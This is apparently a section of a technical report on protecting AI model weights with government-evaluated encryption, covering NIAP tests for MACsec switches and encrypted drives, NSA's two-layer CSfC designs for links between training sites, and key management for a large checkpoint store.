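| Extra key exchanges and fragmentation in IKEv2 (RFCs 7383, 9242 and 9370) | Published between 2014 and 2023 |
| Pre-shared keys in IKEv2 (RFCs 8784 and 9867) | Published in 2020 and 2025 |
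| ML-KEM in IKEv2 | Approved and awaiting publication, July 2026 |
| ML-DSA signatures in IKEv2 | Draft, July 2026 |
| NSA's profile for IPsec | Draft, July 2026 |
| Hybrids in TLS 1.3 (RFC 10024) | Published, August 2026 |
| ML-KEM alone in TLS 1.3 | Approved and awaiting publication, October 2026 |
| NSA's profile for TLS 1.3 | Under review, September 2026 |

The two NSA profiles depend on the other documents for the details, but they are not IETF standards and do not need the IETF's agreement.

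The secondary source sysdesign-wiki lists Cloudflare's IPsec service, Cisco's 8000 series routers from software version 26.1.1 and Fortinet's FortiOS from version 7.6.6 as already supporting ML-KEM in IKEv2. CNSA 2.0 requires ML-DSA-87 certificates and the largest version of ML-KEM, so this support alone does not make a product compliant.

MACsec is further behind. A roadmap from Cisco (2025) starts with pre-shared keys and SKIP, a protocol that lets two routers fetch matching keys from outside key servers. Work on a quantum-resistant MKA comes in the last of three phases, and Cisco describes it as "pre-standard". For now, a company that wants quantum-resistant MACsec will probably have to use pre-shared keys.

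A server with a ConnectX-7 is easier to upgrade for IPsec because the card only encrypts the packets, and software on the server can negotiate the keys. strongSwan, an open-source IKEv2 program for Linux, has supported ML-KEM and multiple key exchanges since version 6.0. A lab that already uses the card for IPsec could therefore make its key establishment quantum-resistant with a software update.

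## What do NIAP evaluations test in network encryptors and drives?

A NIAP evaluation can detect a switch that accepts altered traffic or a self-encrypting drive that stores data unencrypted. But the tests depend on which profiles the vendor claims, and a switch can be added to the Product Compliant List without anyone testing how it encrypts the traffic passing through it.

### From profile to listing

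The vendor first writes a security target, which identifies the exact product, names the Protection Profiles the vendor claims it meets, and explains how it meets each requirement. The laboratory checks this document and the manuals, and runs the profiles' tests.

NIAP can list a product that has some known flaws. According to atsec, it mainly blocks products with "crucial" vulnerabilities, which must meet three conditions, one being that the product uses the affected component in its evaluated configuration. A flaw in a feature that the vendor left out of the evaluation would therefore not count as crucial.

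NIAP evaluations test each class of product against its own profile. One test, for example, checks whether a switch discards a frame that someone altered in transit. FIPS 140-3 validation instead applies the same standard to every cryptographic module, including a requirement that the module stop output when a self-test fails.

NIAP requires at least a CAVP certificate for the algorithms, but not a validated module, according to slides published by the National Cryptologic Foundation. An agency that also needs FIPS 140-3 validation has to check for it separately.

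### Network devices and their add-on modules

Routers, switches, firewalls and VPN gateways share one base profile, the *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025) from ND iTC, a group of vendors, government agencies and testing laboratories. The profile covers secure remote management, logins, audit records and software updates, but gives no assurance about traffic that passes through the device. A switch evaluated against this profile alone may protect its administrator's password well but send a model's weights unencrypted.

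Two add-on modules fill this gap. The VPN gateway module covers IPsec, and the MACsec module covers encrypted Ethernet links. To test a VPN gateway, the evaluator sets rules for which packets the device should encrypt, pass unencrypted or drop, then sends packets of each kind and checks what comes out.

Vendors can use only approved combinations of profiles and modules. ND iTC's *Allowed-with list* (2026), dated 30 March, lists both encryption modules under version 3.0e of the base profile but not under the current version 4.0. Less than three weeks later, NIAP published version 2.0 of the MACsec module, which builds on version 4.0 of the base profile, so the list has probably changed.

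### One altered bit, from requirement to verdict

The MACsec module requires a device to protect each frame with an integrity check value, a tag of 8 to 16 bytes. The sender computes the tag from the frame and the traffic key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results.

With AES-GCM, flipping one encrypted bit flips the same bit in the decrypted data. Without the authentication tag, an attacker who knew a file's layout could therefore change chosen values in it without knowing the key.

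Common Criteria sets out how the laboratory checks this requirement:

1. The vendor describes in the security target how the device creates the tag, including its length and the initialisation value (IV) it uses.
2. The evaluator reads the description and checks that the manual explains any settings.
3. The evaluator connects the device to another MACsec device and places a test computer between them.
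4. The test computer intercepts a valid frame, changes one bit of its contents and sends it on.
5. The device must discard the frame because the tag no longer matches.

If the device accepts the frame, it fails the whole evaluation, because the module's Common Criteria test document requires the evaluator to complete every activity successfully. The vendor would normally fix the fault and ask the laboratory to test again.

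Documentation alone would not get a faulty device through this test. However, the evaluator has to alter only one bit, and the instructions do not require a busy link, so the test could miss a fault that appears only at full speed.

| Requirement | What the evaluator does | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep traffic confidential | Checks that encrypted frames differ and look random | Traffic encrypted with a key the attacker knows would look random too |
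| Reject replayed traffic | Resends old frames and checks that the device discards and logs them | Delayed frames, unless the vendor claims an optional protection |
| Hide the master key from administrators | Looks for it in the management interface and, with console access, the file system | Whether someone could read it from the chips |
| Keep IVs unique with 64-bit packet numbers (optional) | Sends 2^32 + 1 identical frames and compares the first and last | Everything, if the vendor does not claim this feature |

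The packet-number test matters most for fast links. It checks that the device still encrypts the same data differently once the 32 packet-number bits sent with each frame start to repeat. At 10 Gb/s the test takes roughly five minutes. The test document gives the number of frames as 4,294,967,267, which is 30 too few. A laboratory using this figure would stop just before the packet number wrapped round, although the mismatched numbers should reveal the mistake.

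In a 2025 draft of the module, Common Criteria expected any device capable of 40 Gb/s or more to support 64-bit packet numbers, but made the requirement optional because slower devices do not need them. It is still optional in the 2026 version. Buyers can check a switch's security target to see whether the vendor claimed it.

### Two profiles for one drive

NIAP uses two profiles for full-drive encryption. The first, "authorisation acquisition", covers the part that asks for a password, smart card or other proof that the user may unlock the drive. The second, "encryption engine", covers the part that holds the data key and encrypts the data. The two parts can come from different vendors, or one product can claim both profiles.

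The authorisation software checks or processes what the user provides, then produces a secret called the border encryption value and passes it to the encryption engine. The engine uses this value to unlock the data key, often through a chain of intermediate keys. A self-encrypting drive is usually the engine, so its evaluation may not cover the software or key server that unlocks the drive.

To test a hardware engine, the evaluator writes a known pattern to several places on the drive, has the drive replace its data key, and reads the same places again. The drive passes if the pattern has changed, since an unchanged pattern means the drive was not encrypting it.

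This test alone could not show that the data key depends on the password. In 2018 Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel, researchers at Radboud University, reported that some Crucial and Samsung drives encrypted data but did not cryptographically tie the key to the password, at least in some modes. Someone who modified the drive's firmware could get the data without the password. The profiles require the vendor to document the whole chain of keys so that the laboratory can find such faults, which an ordinary test of reading and writing would miss.

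These profiles mainly address the loss or theft of a switched-off drive, so, like FIPS 140-3, they do not cover an intruder on a running server.

### What the tests leave out

None of the MACsec tests measure throughput. A switch could pass all of them and still slow down badly with encryption turned on, so a buyer has to run separate performance tests.

The network-device profile also does not require devices to resist physical attack. ND iTC assumes that the site protects the equipment and that administrators are trustworthy and install updates regularly. These assumptions are reasonable for a guarded government facility but less safe for a company that rents space in someone else's data centre or worries about a bribed employee.

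The profile requires a description of the device's interfaces, independent testing and a basic vulnerability survey, but no review of source code or of the vendor's development process. These requirements closely match level 1 of the seven Common Criteria assurance levels, which sec-certs' *PP-Module for MACsec Ethernet Encryption Version 1.0* gives for the older MACsec module. Level 4 is the lowest level that requires laboratories to examine some source code. A NIAP evaluation would probably miss a well-hidden back door that stayed inactive during testing.

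The rules for the MACsec module let the laboratory watch the vendor run its own tests instead of running every test itself, provided the vendor's tests meet the published instructions. This saves time, especially when a test needs special equipment, but gives the vendor more control over the test conditions.

### The dates in Policy Letter 33

NIAP will soon refuse products with older cryptography. Its Policy Letter 33 sets separate dates for CNSA 1.0, which still allows RSA and elliptic curves at larger key sizes, and for the quantum-resistant CNSA 2.0. The dates below come from atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*.

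| Date | What NIAP will do |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Refuse new evaluations of products that do not meet at least CNSA 1.0 |
| 1 July 2027 | Stop listing products that do not meet at least CNSA 1.0 |
| 1 January 2028 | Refuse new evaluations of products that do not meet CNSA 2.0 in every cryptographic function |
| 1 January 2029 | Stop listing products that do not meet CNSA 2.0 |

A vendor can therefore start an evaluation on time and still miss the listing date. NIAP will also give CNSA 2.0 products priority when it assigns reviewers, which makes delays more likely for other products. It plans to archive older listed products but has not set the dates. Certificates for products that do not meet CNSA 1.0 last at most two years and cannot be extended.

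The first deadline changes little for vendors using the newest profiles. NIAP's table of permitted algorithms overrides every profile and already enforces CNSA 1.0 in all evaluations under the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria, according to atsec's *What NIAP’s Latest CAVP Mapping Means for CNSA Compliance*. If a profile allows AES-128 but the table does not, the vendor cannot use AES-128. Both the current network-device profile and the new MACsec module follow the 2022 edition.

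The 2028 deadline is much harder to meet because it covers every cryptographic function. NIAP would refuse a MACsec switch that relied on elliptic curves for administrator connections or on RSA signatures to check its firmware, even if it protected its traffic with 256-bit pre-shared keys.

During 2027, NIAP will still accept CNSA 1.0 products, although NSA will already require CNSA 2.0 for new purchases. NSA's exception for products validated against NIAP profiles presumably allows these purchases. A switch that enters evaluation in December 2027 could join the list as late as December 2028 without any quantum-resistant algorithms for key establishment or signatures.

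Products evaluated abroad, which the United States can accept under a mutual recognition agreement, may include algorithms outside NIAP's table. To get on the American list, they need a "CNSA-only" mode that turns those algorithms off, with instructions in the administrator's manual. NIAP checks for the mode and the instructions before listing the product, but the customer still has to turn the mode on.

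### Could AI hardware get on the list?

A server's network card is harder to fit under the MACsec module than a switch is. The module applies to hardware appliances, and when an Ethernet card does the encryption, the evaluation must cover the whole device that contains it. That device must also meet the base profile, in which ND iTC assumes that the device isn't used as a general-purpose computer. A server full of GPUs running training software breaks that assumption.

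NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 therefore appears ineligible for the list as a MACsec encryptor while installed in such a server. An encryption gateway built around the same card might be eligible. For IPsec, NIAP has a separate module for VPN clients on ordinary operating systems, which could suit a server better. A DPU is harder to classify because it has its own processors and does mostly network work. Its vendor might be able to present it as a network device, but the DPU would need its own secure administration, audit records and updates.

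The MACsec section of the CSfC Components List includes no server network cards, but NIAP may still have listed one, because NSA requires some features that NIAP treats as optional. A switch on the CSfC list may also be too slow for an AI fabric. A buyer would have to look up the exact model and confirm that its evaluation included the MACsec module.

### Do narrow profiles reward paperwork?

Critics made this complaint about the Common Criteria long before the current profiles. In 2002 Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that Microsoft had spent heavily on documents showing that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements. Microsoft had obtained a level 4 certificate under a profile that assumed users were not hostile.

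NIAP later moved away from the higher assurance levels and towards narrow profiles with prescribed tests. It wanted evaluations to be achievable and repeatable, so that two laboratories testing the same product would reach the same verdict. Buyers can also compare products more easily when they have passed the same tests.

A narrow profile can still miss the function that matters most to the buyer. In February 2025 NIAP updated its rules so that a profile must cover a product's "core functionality", meaning the main purpose the vendor markets it for. *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, published by atsec, quotes NIAP's reason for the change, which is to make evaluations "cover a meaningful set of security requirements". The update should make it harder to list a VPN gateway without testing its VPN, though a vendor that sells one device for several purposes may still be able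 to dispute which is the main one.

The complaint about paperwork is still fair for some requirements. For example, the MACsec module has no separate test of whether a device generates unpredictable traffic keys. The evaluator reads the vendor's explanation and relies on tests of the random number generator and of MACsec in general, so a poor source of randomness might go unnoticed. Vendors also have little reason to exceed the profile. The ND iTC does not allow them to add their own requirements to an evaluation, so a switch with excellent tamper protection gets the same listing as one with none.

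## Why does NSA require two layers of commercial encryption for classified traffic?

NSA considers one properly implemented layer of commercial encryption cryptographically strong enough to protect classified data in transit. It requires a second because a device can expose data even when its algorithms are sound. An administrator may misconfigure it, an operator may make a mistake, or an attacker may exploit a flaw in its software. With two layers, the data stays protected unless both fail at once.

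Juniper's NetScreen firewalls show the kind of failure NSA has in mind. In December 2015 Juniper disclosed that someone had planted code in the firewalls' operating system that could let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic. The firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator with the suspected back door, and the intruder had replaced one of its fixed points. A customer who relied on a NetScreen alone had no defence against this. If an encryptor from another manufacturer had already encrypted the data, an eavesdropper who broke the NetScreen's layer would still have had to break the other one.

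### How much the second layer helps

Suppose each layer has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both layers fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundredth of the risk with one layer. The risk could be even lower, because the traffic is exposed only if both faults exist at the same time. If the operator finds and repairs each fault within a month, two faults in the same year will usually not overlap.

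Suppose both devices use the same cryptographic library, and flaws in it cause a fifth of each device's failures. These flaws would break both layers at once with a probability of 0.2%, or 1 in 500. The chance of both devices failing independently adds less than 0.01%, so the second layer now makes the link only about five times safer. Halving the other faults would hardly change that figure.

Using different programmers reduces shared faults but does not eliminate them. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, then ran a million tests on each version. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Two manufacturers that implement IPsec from the same specification could likewise misread the same paragraph.

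NSA's rules also allow both layers to share a weakness, because both draw on the same approved set of algorithms. If both tunnels use ML-KEM, a mathematical breakthrough against it would break both. Allowing this is consistent with NSA's confidence in its algorithms, but November's lattice results make the gap more serious. An operator could close it by using ML-KEM in one layer and pre-shared keys in the other.

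### From red to black and back

The Multi-Site Connectivity package is NSA's design for connecting networks of the same classification across an untrusted network. NSA's *Capability Packages* lists version 1.3.0, dated 27 March 2026, as the approved version. The package calls unencrypted data red, data encrypted once gray, and data encrypted twice black.

A packet from a server at site A to a server at site B takes the following route:

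1. The server sends the packet unencrypted over site A's red network.
2. The inner encryptor encrypts the packet for its counterpart at site B and sends it into the gray network, which may be just a short cable.
3. The outer encryptor encrypts the result again and sends it into the black network, such as a telephone company's fibre or the internet.
4. At site B, the outer encryptor removes its layer and the inner encryptor removes the other, which returns the packet to a red network.

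Someone who taps the black network has to defeat both layers to read the packet. The tap still reveals when the sites communicate and roughly how much they send. If the outer layer is IPsec, the tap also reveals the addresses of the outer encryptors, but not those of the servers.

The encryption ends at each site's inner encryptor. If site C connects only through site B, traffic from site A to site C may cross B's red network unencrypted. NSA says the middle site in such a chain can read traffic between the other two.

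Each layer can use IPsec or MACsec, which gives four combinations.

| Inner layer | Outer layer | Black network | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec | IPsec | Any IP network | IPsec gateways limit the speed of both layers |
| IPsec | MACsec | An Ethernet link or service | The IPsec gateway limits the speed |
| MACsec | IPsec | Any IP network | Something has to wrap the Ethernet frames in IP packets before the outer layer |
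| MACsec | MACsec | An Ethernet link or service | The outer devices have to pass on the inner devices' key messages |

The last complication is that MACsec devices normally address their key messages to the next device on the link, so by default the inner devices would try to agree keys with the outer ones instead of with each other. Two layers of MACsec are probably still the best choice for a fast private link, because switches can encrypt Ethernet frames in hardware at the speed of the port.

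### What counts as independent

NSA's rules target the shared faults that would undo the benefit of a second layer:

- The inner and outer encryptors must come from different manufacturers, unless NSA has accepted two products from one manufacturer as independent.
- They must run different operating systems.
- They must use different cryptographic libraries.
- They must be physically separate devices, so an agency can't run two virtual gateways on one server.

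A manufacturer that wants to supply both layers has to document what the two products have in common, including their cryptographic hardware, operating systems, libraries and development teams. NSA requires the code bases to be "significantly different". The manufacturer must also show that the supply-chain risk is no greater than with two vendors, which seems hard to prove when one company's employees could tamper with both products.

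As of January 2025, NSA's Components List named three manufacturers with letters accepting this kind of independence, Curtiss-Wright, Samsung and Galleon. All three letters concern encryption of stored data and none covers a pair of network encryptors, so an agency building a link between sites would normally have to buy from two companies.

Mergers can make it harder to get the two layers from different manufacturers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which already owned Aruba, bought Juniper in July 2025. An Aruba switch and a Juniper firewall used to come from two manufacturers and now arguably come from one, although their code has not changed. NSA could presumably still accept them as independent, but someone would have to document that independence.

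Under the package, administrators also manage the inner encryptor from a workstation on the red side and the outer encryptor from a separate workstation on the gray side, so a virus on one workstation can't reconfigure both layers. This doesn't protect against an administrator who has access to both, so an agency worried about insiders would need to give the two jobs to different people.

### Registration and yearly renewal

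NSA encourages agencies to make contact about registration before they buy equipment or settle on a design. The agency then configures and tests the system, and its authorising official signs the forms. For a link between sites, the submission includes:

- a compliance checklist and network diagrams
- a description of how the agency will operate the link
- the policies for issuing certificates
- a continuity plan for emergencies
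- the test results.

If NSA finds that the design complies, it sends a letter acknowledging the registration, which is normally valid for one year. The registering agency has to show each year that the installation still complies.

Renewing a registration can require changes to the equipment. An agency can operate under an old version of a package until its registration expires, but must then meet the current version and replace any product that NSA has moved to its archived list. NSA reviews the packages twice a year, so a link that complied when the agency built it may need new hardware within a year or two.

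NSA recommends, but does not require, that agencies hire a "trusted integrator", a company that NSA has vetted to design and build these systems. The integrator needs at least one team member with a security clearance for the data involved. The integrator does not approve the design.

The yearly check has an advantage over a product certificate, which doesn't cover how the customer has set up the product. However, NSA mainly reviews documents, and the agency's own official vouches for the checklist, so NSA would probably miss any mistake that the agency's testers miss.

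### CNSA 2.0 is still an objective

A capability package can give both a threshold and an objective for a requirement. The threshold is the minimum, while the objective is better and may become the minimum in a later version of the package. NSA's packages for Multi-Site Connectivity and campus wireless networks both list the quantum-resistant algorithms of CNSA 2.0 as an objective.

An agency can therefore still register a link that uses older algorithms to establish its keys. In September 2026 NSA's guidance on CSfC still listed 3,072-bit RSA, Diffie-Hellman of the same size and the elliptic curve P-384 as the choices for key exchange. If both layers use these, the second adds little protection against an eavesdropper who records the traffic and later gets a quantum computer. The eavesdropper would break the outer key exchange, decrypt the recording and then do the same to the inner layer.

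NSA tells agencies whose intelligence must stay secret for a long time to ask how they can use symmetric keys instead of public-key cryptography. Strong pre-shared keys in even one layer would keep an attacker who records traffic now from decrypting it later with a quantum computer, provided that nobody sends those keys over a link that such a computer could break.

The threshold is also hard to reconcile with the rule that new purchases must meet CNSA 2.0 from 1 January 2027. NSA's exception for products already validated against a CSfC profile partly resolves this. An agency designing a link now would still be wise to treat the objective as the requirement, because it must meet the current version at each renewal.

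### A link between two AI training sites

The table shows roughly what an agency would need to copy checkpoints between two training sites under this package, using a single path without spares.

| Equipment | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Inner encryptors | 2 | One at each site |
| Outer encryptors | 2 | One at each site |
| Black-side routers | 2 | Choose the path between sites |
| Management workstations | 2 | One for each layer, if one site manages both ends |
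| Certificate authorities | 2 | One for each layer, unless the link uses pre-shared keys |

The total is eight to ten machines, plus whatever collects the logs. A second path for reliability would add six more. That is few compared with the thousands of servers in a cluster, because the encryptors sit at the edge of each site and their number depends on link capacity, not on the number of accelerators.

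Several rules would affect the design more than the cost of the machines would. The outer encryptor must not route traffic, so a separate router at each end, in the black network, has to find another path when a fibre fails. This is presumably because a router exchanges messages with equipment the agency does not control, and each extra protocol gives an attacker another way in. Many of the switches on NSA's list can also route, so their operators would have to leave routing off. The two routers are unnecessary if a single fibre runs directly between the outer encryptors.

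The agency also has to protect gray equipment as if it were classified, because only one layer of encryption protects the data there, and someone who can reach the gray network can attack the inner encryptor directly. For example, an agency that rents space in a commercial data centre could not put the outer encryptor in a shared room where the telephone companies' cables arrive. It would have to guard everything up to the black side of that encryptor to the same standard as the servers.

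Pre-shared keys must come from an NSA-approved source. A weak or copied key would defeat a layer without leaving any sign in the equipment.

If the two sites are buildings on one campus, the agency can instead use a protected distribution system, a cable in hardened or monitored conduit that can carry classified data unencrypted. NSA sees a "strong business case" for replacing these systems with CSfC because they may cost more and be harder to maintain, but it leaves the comparison to each agency. The conduit might still be cheaper for a link of a few hundred metres that runs at many terabits a second.

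### Which products are listed, and how fast are they?

Agencies can build these links only from products on the Components List. To be listed, a product must pass a NIAP evaluation, and its vendor must sign an agreement with NSA to fix vulnerabilities promptly. NSA also considers the vendor's record of fixing flaws, its supply chain and any foreign ownership, so it can reject a product that passed every test. Open-source software, such as the IPsec program strongSwan, can qualify only if someone takes responsibility for its evaluation and upkeep.

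NSA updates the list every two to three weeks. The January 2025 edition had 12 entries for MACsec devices, ten from Cisco and two from Aruba that appear to be duplicates. It had 15 entries for IPsec gateways, from seven companies. The list gives model numbers but no port speeds, so the speeds below come from the manufacturers' hardware descriptions.

| Product on the January 2025 list | Listed for | Fastest ports |
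|---|---|---|
| Cisco Catalyst 9500X and 9600X switches | MACsec | 400 Gb/s |
| Cisco Catalyst 9300X switches | MACsec | 100 Gb/s |
| Aruba 8360v2 switches | MACsec | 100 Gb/s |
| Juniper SRX4600 and SRX5000 firewalls | IPsec | 100 Gb/s |
| Cisco Firepower 9300 firewalls | IPsec | 100 Gb/s |
| Cisco Catalyst 8500L router | IPsec and MACsec | 10 Gb/s |

Port speed is only an upper limit on encrypted throughput. A firewall often encrypts more slowly than its ports can run, and some switches support MACsec only on certain ports.

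Only Cisco had 400 Gb/s ports, which makes a two-layer link at that speed difficult. An agency could ask NSA to accept two Cisco products as independent, but the listed Cisco switches all run the same operating system, IOS-XE. Alternatively, it could split the traffic across four 100 Gb/s channels, using Cisco switches for one layer and Aruba switches for the other.

One such channel would usually be enough for copying checkpoints. A 2-terabyte checkpoint would take 2 minutes 40 seconds at 100 Gb/s. Two layers of MACsec add 64 bytes to each frame, or about 4% with 1,500-byte packets, which brings the time to about 2 minutes 47 seconds. Through a 10 Gb/s router, the copy would take nearly half an hour. But if the agency trained one model across both sites and the accelerators had to exchange 8 terabits a second, it would need more than 80 channels at 100 Gb/s.

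The list has grown since January 2025. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Wave Relay Devices Receive NSA Approval for Classified Communications* (2025) reported that Persistent Systems' Wave Relay radios had joined both the IPsec and the MACsec sections. These battlefield radios are far too slow for this purpose. Persistent uses its own MACsec and IPsec as the two layers, which requires NSA to accept them as independent. Products also leave the list, and many of the January 2025 entries relied on evaluations completed in 2022 or 2023.

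A device may also be listed without being tested for a feature it needs at high speed. NSA can require vendors to include optional NIAP tests, but an earlier version of NSA's *CSfC Selections for MACSEC Ethernet Encryption Devices* required none for MACsec. A vendor could apparently get a switch listed under that version without showing that it supported 64-bit packet numbers, which a 400 Gb/s link needs to avoid changing keys every few minutes.

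### Who can register a link

Registration is for the owners of National Security Systems. If an AI company runs such a system under contract to an agency, the agency registers the link and its authorising official signs for it. A company that wants to protect its own weights can't register.

A lab could still copy most of the design, because the package is public and anyone can buy most of the listed switches and firewalls. It could put a Cisco switch and an Aruba switch at each end of its fibre, manage them from separate workstations and generate its own pre-shared keys with a validated random number generator. But it would not have NSA's yearly review or see the classified risk assessments that NSA gives to agencies and cleared integrators. Those assessments presumably describe weaknesses in particular designs and products that the public package leaves out.

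## Can the classified data-at-rest rules protect model checkpoints?

NSA's rules for stored classified data would protect a checkpoint on a drive that someone steals, returns or throws away. They would do little to protect a checkpoint on a running system, because both layers of encryption are unlocked while the system is in use. A checkpoint store runs day and night, so they are unlocked almost all the time.

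The rules are in the Data-at-Rest capability package. NSA lists version 5.1.0, dated March 2026, as the approved version. Like the package for links between sites, the Data-at-Rest package requires two independent layers of encryption so that one faulty product does not expose the data.

### Choosing the two layers

An agency builds its layers from four kinds of encryption, and NSA approves six pairings of them. The counts below come from a copy of NSA's Components List whose newest drive entry dates from June 2026.

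| Kind of encryption | What it encrypts | Entries on the list | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware full-drive | Everything written to a drive, using the drive's own controller or a separate encryptor | 12 | Seagate's NVMe drives |
| Software full-drive | Everything the operating system writes to a drive or volume | 10 | CACI's Archon, which uses Linux disk encryption |
| File | Individual files | 3 | Samsung Knox File Encryption |
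| Platform | The storage of a phone or tablet | 5 | Google's Pixel phones |

Self-encrypting drives are the obvious first layer for a checkpoint store. The second could be file encryption or software full-drive encryption.

File encryption would be better in principle. A training server could encrypt each checkpoint before sending it to the store, where it would stay encrypted until an authorised program opened it. However, the only listed file encryption products are three versions of Samsung Knox, which run on Galaxy phones and tablets. An agency that wants listed products therefore has to pair its drives with software full-drive encryption.

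### When NSA counts the data as protected

NSA claims protection only when the device is switched off, or when it is on but "unauthenticated", meaning nobody has yet supplied the credentials to unlock it. If an operator has unlocked only one of the two encryption layers, the other still protects the data. Once both are unlocked, any software with access to the storage can read the data. NSA explicitly applies the same limit to networked storage.

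This suits a laptop, which a thief is likely to find switched off or waiting for a login. A large storage system is built to avoid both states. Manufacturers usually install storage controllers in pairs, so that when one fails or restarts for an update, the other takes over its drives. As a result, the drives can stay powered and unlocked for years.

A drive pulled from the rack loses power and locks, so it reaches the protected state even though the rest of the store is running. The package's rules are therefore useful for a store that never shuts down, but only against threats to drives that leave it.

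### Where the keys live in a store of 4,800 drives

Suppose an agency keeps its checkpoints on 4,800 NVMe drives in NetApp storage arrays. NetApp's larger models support at most 240 NVMe drives per pair of controllers, according to the security target for its drive-encryption product (NetApp, 2026). The agency would therefore need at least 20 pairs, or 40 controllers, all running NetApp's ONTAP operating system.

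In the hardware layer, self-encrypting drives from other manufacturers encrypt the data, and NetApp Storage Encryption (NSE) manages the keys that unlock the drives. For the software layer, the agency could use NetApp Volume Encryption (NVE), which encrypts data in ONTAP before it reaches the drives. NVE encrypts volumes, the sections of storage that users see, which usually span many drives.

| Secret | Where it lives | What unlocks it |
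|---|---|---|
| Drive's data key | Inside the drive | The authentication key |
| Authentication key, 32 random bytes | In ONTAP's onboard key manager, encrypted | The cluster key |
| Cluster key, 32 random bytes | Shared by every controller in the cluster, encrypted when stored | A key derived from the passphrase |
| Cluster passphrase, 64 to 256 characters | With the operators | Nothing, because a person has to enter it |
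| NVE's volume key | In ONTAP, encrypted when stored | Another key in ONTAP |

This arrangement fixes a weakness of protecting a self-encrypting drive with an ordinary password. Someone who steals one drive would have to guess a 32-byte random key to unlock it, which is impossible in practice. The passphrase matters much more, because it ultimately unlocks every drive in the cluster.

While the store is running, its controllers need usable keys. ONTAP must present the authentication key to a drive and keep the volume keys available to decrypt data in software. Someone who could read a controller's memory could therefore probably obtain the keys needed to get through both layers.

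### Restarting thousands of drives

After a power failure, all 4,800 drives are locked. ONTAP unlocks them once it has the passphrase, so nobody has to enter a password for each drive. But NSE's evaluated configuration requires an operator to enter the passphrase every time an array starts. If one person has to enter it on each of the 40 controllers and each entry takes two minutes, that would take 80 minutes.

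A passphrase of at least 64 characters is also hard to remember or type. Operators would probably paste it from a laptop or a password manager, which would then need as much protection as the store. Several people would need access to the passphrase, since a power failure can happen at night.

NSE can instead fetch its keys from an external key server, which would make restarts much easier, but NetApp excludes this option from the evaluated configuration. The Components List also has no category for servers that manage keys for stored data, so an agency could not pick one from the list.

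The package's use case for unattended operations covers equipment that has to work with nobody present, as a checkpoint store does for most of the year. It does not extend NSA's protection to data that is already unlocked. In NetApp's evaluated configuration, the store could run unattended, but someone would have to be present to restart it.

In any product, automatic unlocking that lets a machine get all its keys without help after a power failure also lets a thief start the machine if he takes both it and the source of its keys. Keeping the key server in another building reduces this risk, provided that the server stops supplying keys when someone moves the machine. This separation does not stop an intruder who controls the machine where it is installed.

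### The other rules, applied to the store

| Rule | What the agency would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for each layer | Unlock the drives and the volumes with different secrets | NetApp's two products may share one passphrase |
| Continuous physical control | Guard the racks, consoles and spare drives at all times | A rented data centre has other people's staff in it |
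| Supply-chain assessment | Assess the risk of tampering before using each product | New drives keep arriving as old ones fail |
| Cryptographic erase | Destroy the key so that the encrypted data becomes useless | A failed drive may not respond to the command |
| Listed products | Check that both layers are still listed at each renewal | A lapsed listing could affect thousands of drives |

Physical control matters because encryption does not prevent tampering with the machine. An intruder with a few minutes alone in the server room could attach a recorder to a controller's console cable and capture the passphrase at the next restart. The cable is an obvious target in NetApp's evaluated configuration, which requires operators to do all administration through it.

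If 1% of the drives failed each year, the agency would replace about 48, or almost one a week. Any replacement drive could carry altered firmware, so the agency would have to control where each drive came from and who handled it. A failed drive might be too broken to erase, but its contents would still be encrypted twice. The agency's own rules would determine whether it could return the failed drive to the manufacturer or had to destroy it.

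Volume encryption also makes it easier to delete a model. A checkpoint is usually spread over many drives that also hold other data, so erasing one drive would leave most of the checkpoint in place and destroy some of the other data. If the checkpoint has its own volume, the operator can make the whole checkpoint unreadable at once by destroying that volume's key, although backups encrypted under other keys would survive.

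The listing rule could be expensive. Seagate's NVMe drives were listed based on an April 2024 evaluation, and the certification was extended in April 2026. If it had lapsed, an agency renewing its registration might have had to ask NSA for an exception or replace every drive.

### Do any listed products make a valid pair?

NIAP evaluates encryption engines separately from the software that unlocks them, so an entry on the Components List often covers only half of an encryption layer. Seagate's NVMe drives are listed only as engines, and NSE only as unlocking software. An agency that combines a listed half with an unlisted one has to file a deviation request with NSA.

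NSE and NVE are the listed products best suited to a large array, but together they probably fail the independence rule. NSA normally wants the two layers to come from different manufacturers, and NetApp's software would control the keys to both. The security target for NVE from NetApp (2026) lists the same ONTAP version and the same two cryptographic modules as the one for NSE. A serious flaw in ONTAP could therefore expose both layers, even if the encryption in Seagate's drives worked perfectly.

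NetApp could argue that the drive maker's encryption engine makes the hardware layer independent. NSA might accept that argument, but its published approvals for single-manufacturer pairs cover only products from KLC Group, Curtiss-Wright and Samsung.

| Hardware layer | Software layer | Meets the independence rule? | Suitable for 4,800 drives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSE with Seagate NVMe drives | NVE | Doubtful | Yes, if NetApp supports those drives in its arrays |
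| KLC's CipherDriveOne with Seagate NVMe drives | CACI's Archon | Apparently | Possibly, in ordinary servers |
| KLC's CipherDriveOne with KLC's Advantech drives | KLC's CipherDriveOne Kryptr | Yes, NSA has approved the pair | Unlikely |
| Curtiss-Wright's DTS1+ hardware layer | DTS1+ software layer | Yes, NSA has approved the pair | No, it is a small portable unit |

The second pair is the most promising. CipherDriveOne unlocks self-encrypting drives, and StorageNewsletter reported that KLC and Seagate intended their combined product for servers and RAID systems (groups of drives that act as one) as well as individual computers. CACI would supply the other layer, so the two layers would have different manufacturers and different encryption code. The agency would still have to check that all three products work together, because being on the list does not show that they do.

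It would also lose the convenience of an array. With 24 drives in each server, the store would need 200 servers. If each server had one credential for each of its two layers, operators would have to enter 400 credentials after a power failure, which would take one person more than six and a half hours at one a minute. The agency would also need other software to combine the servers into one store.

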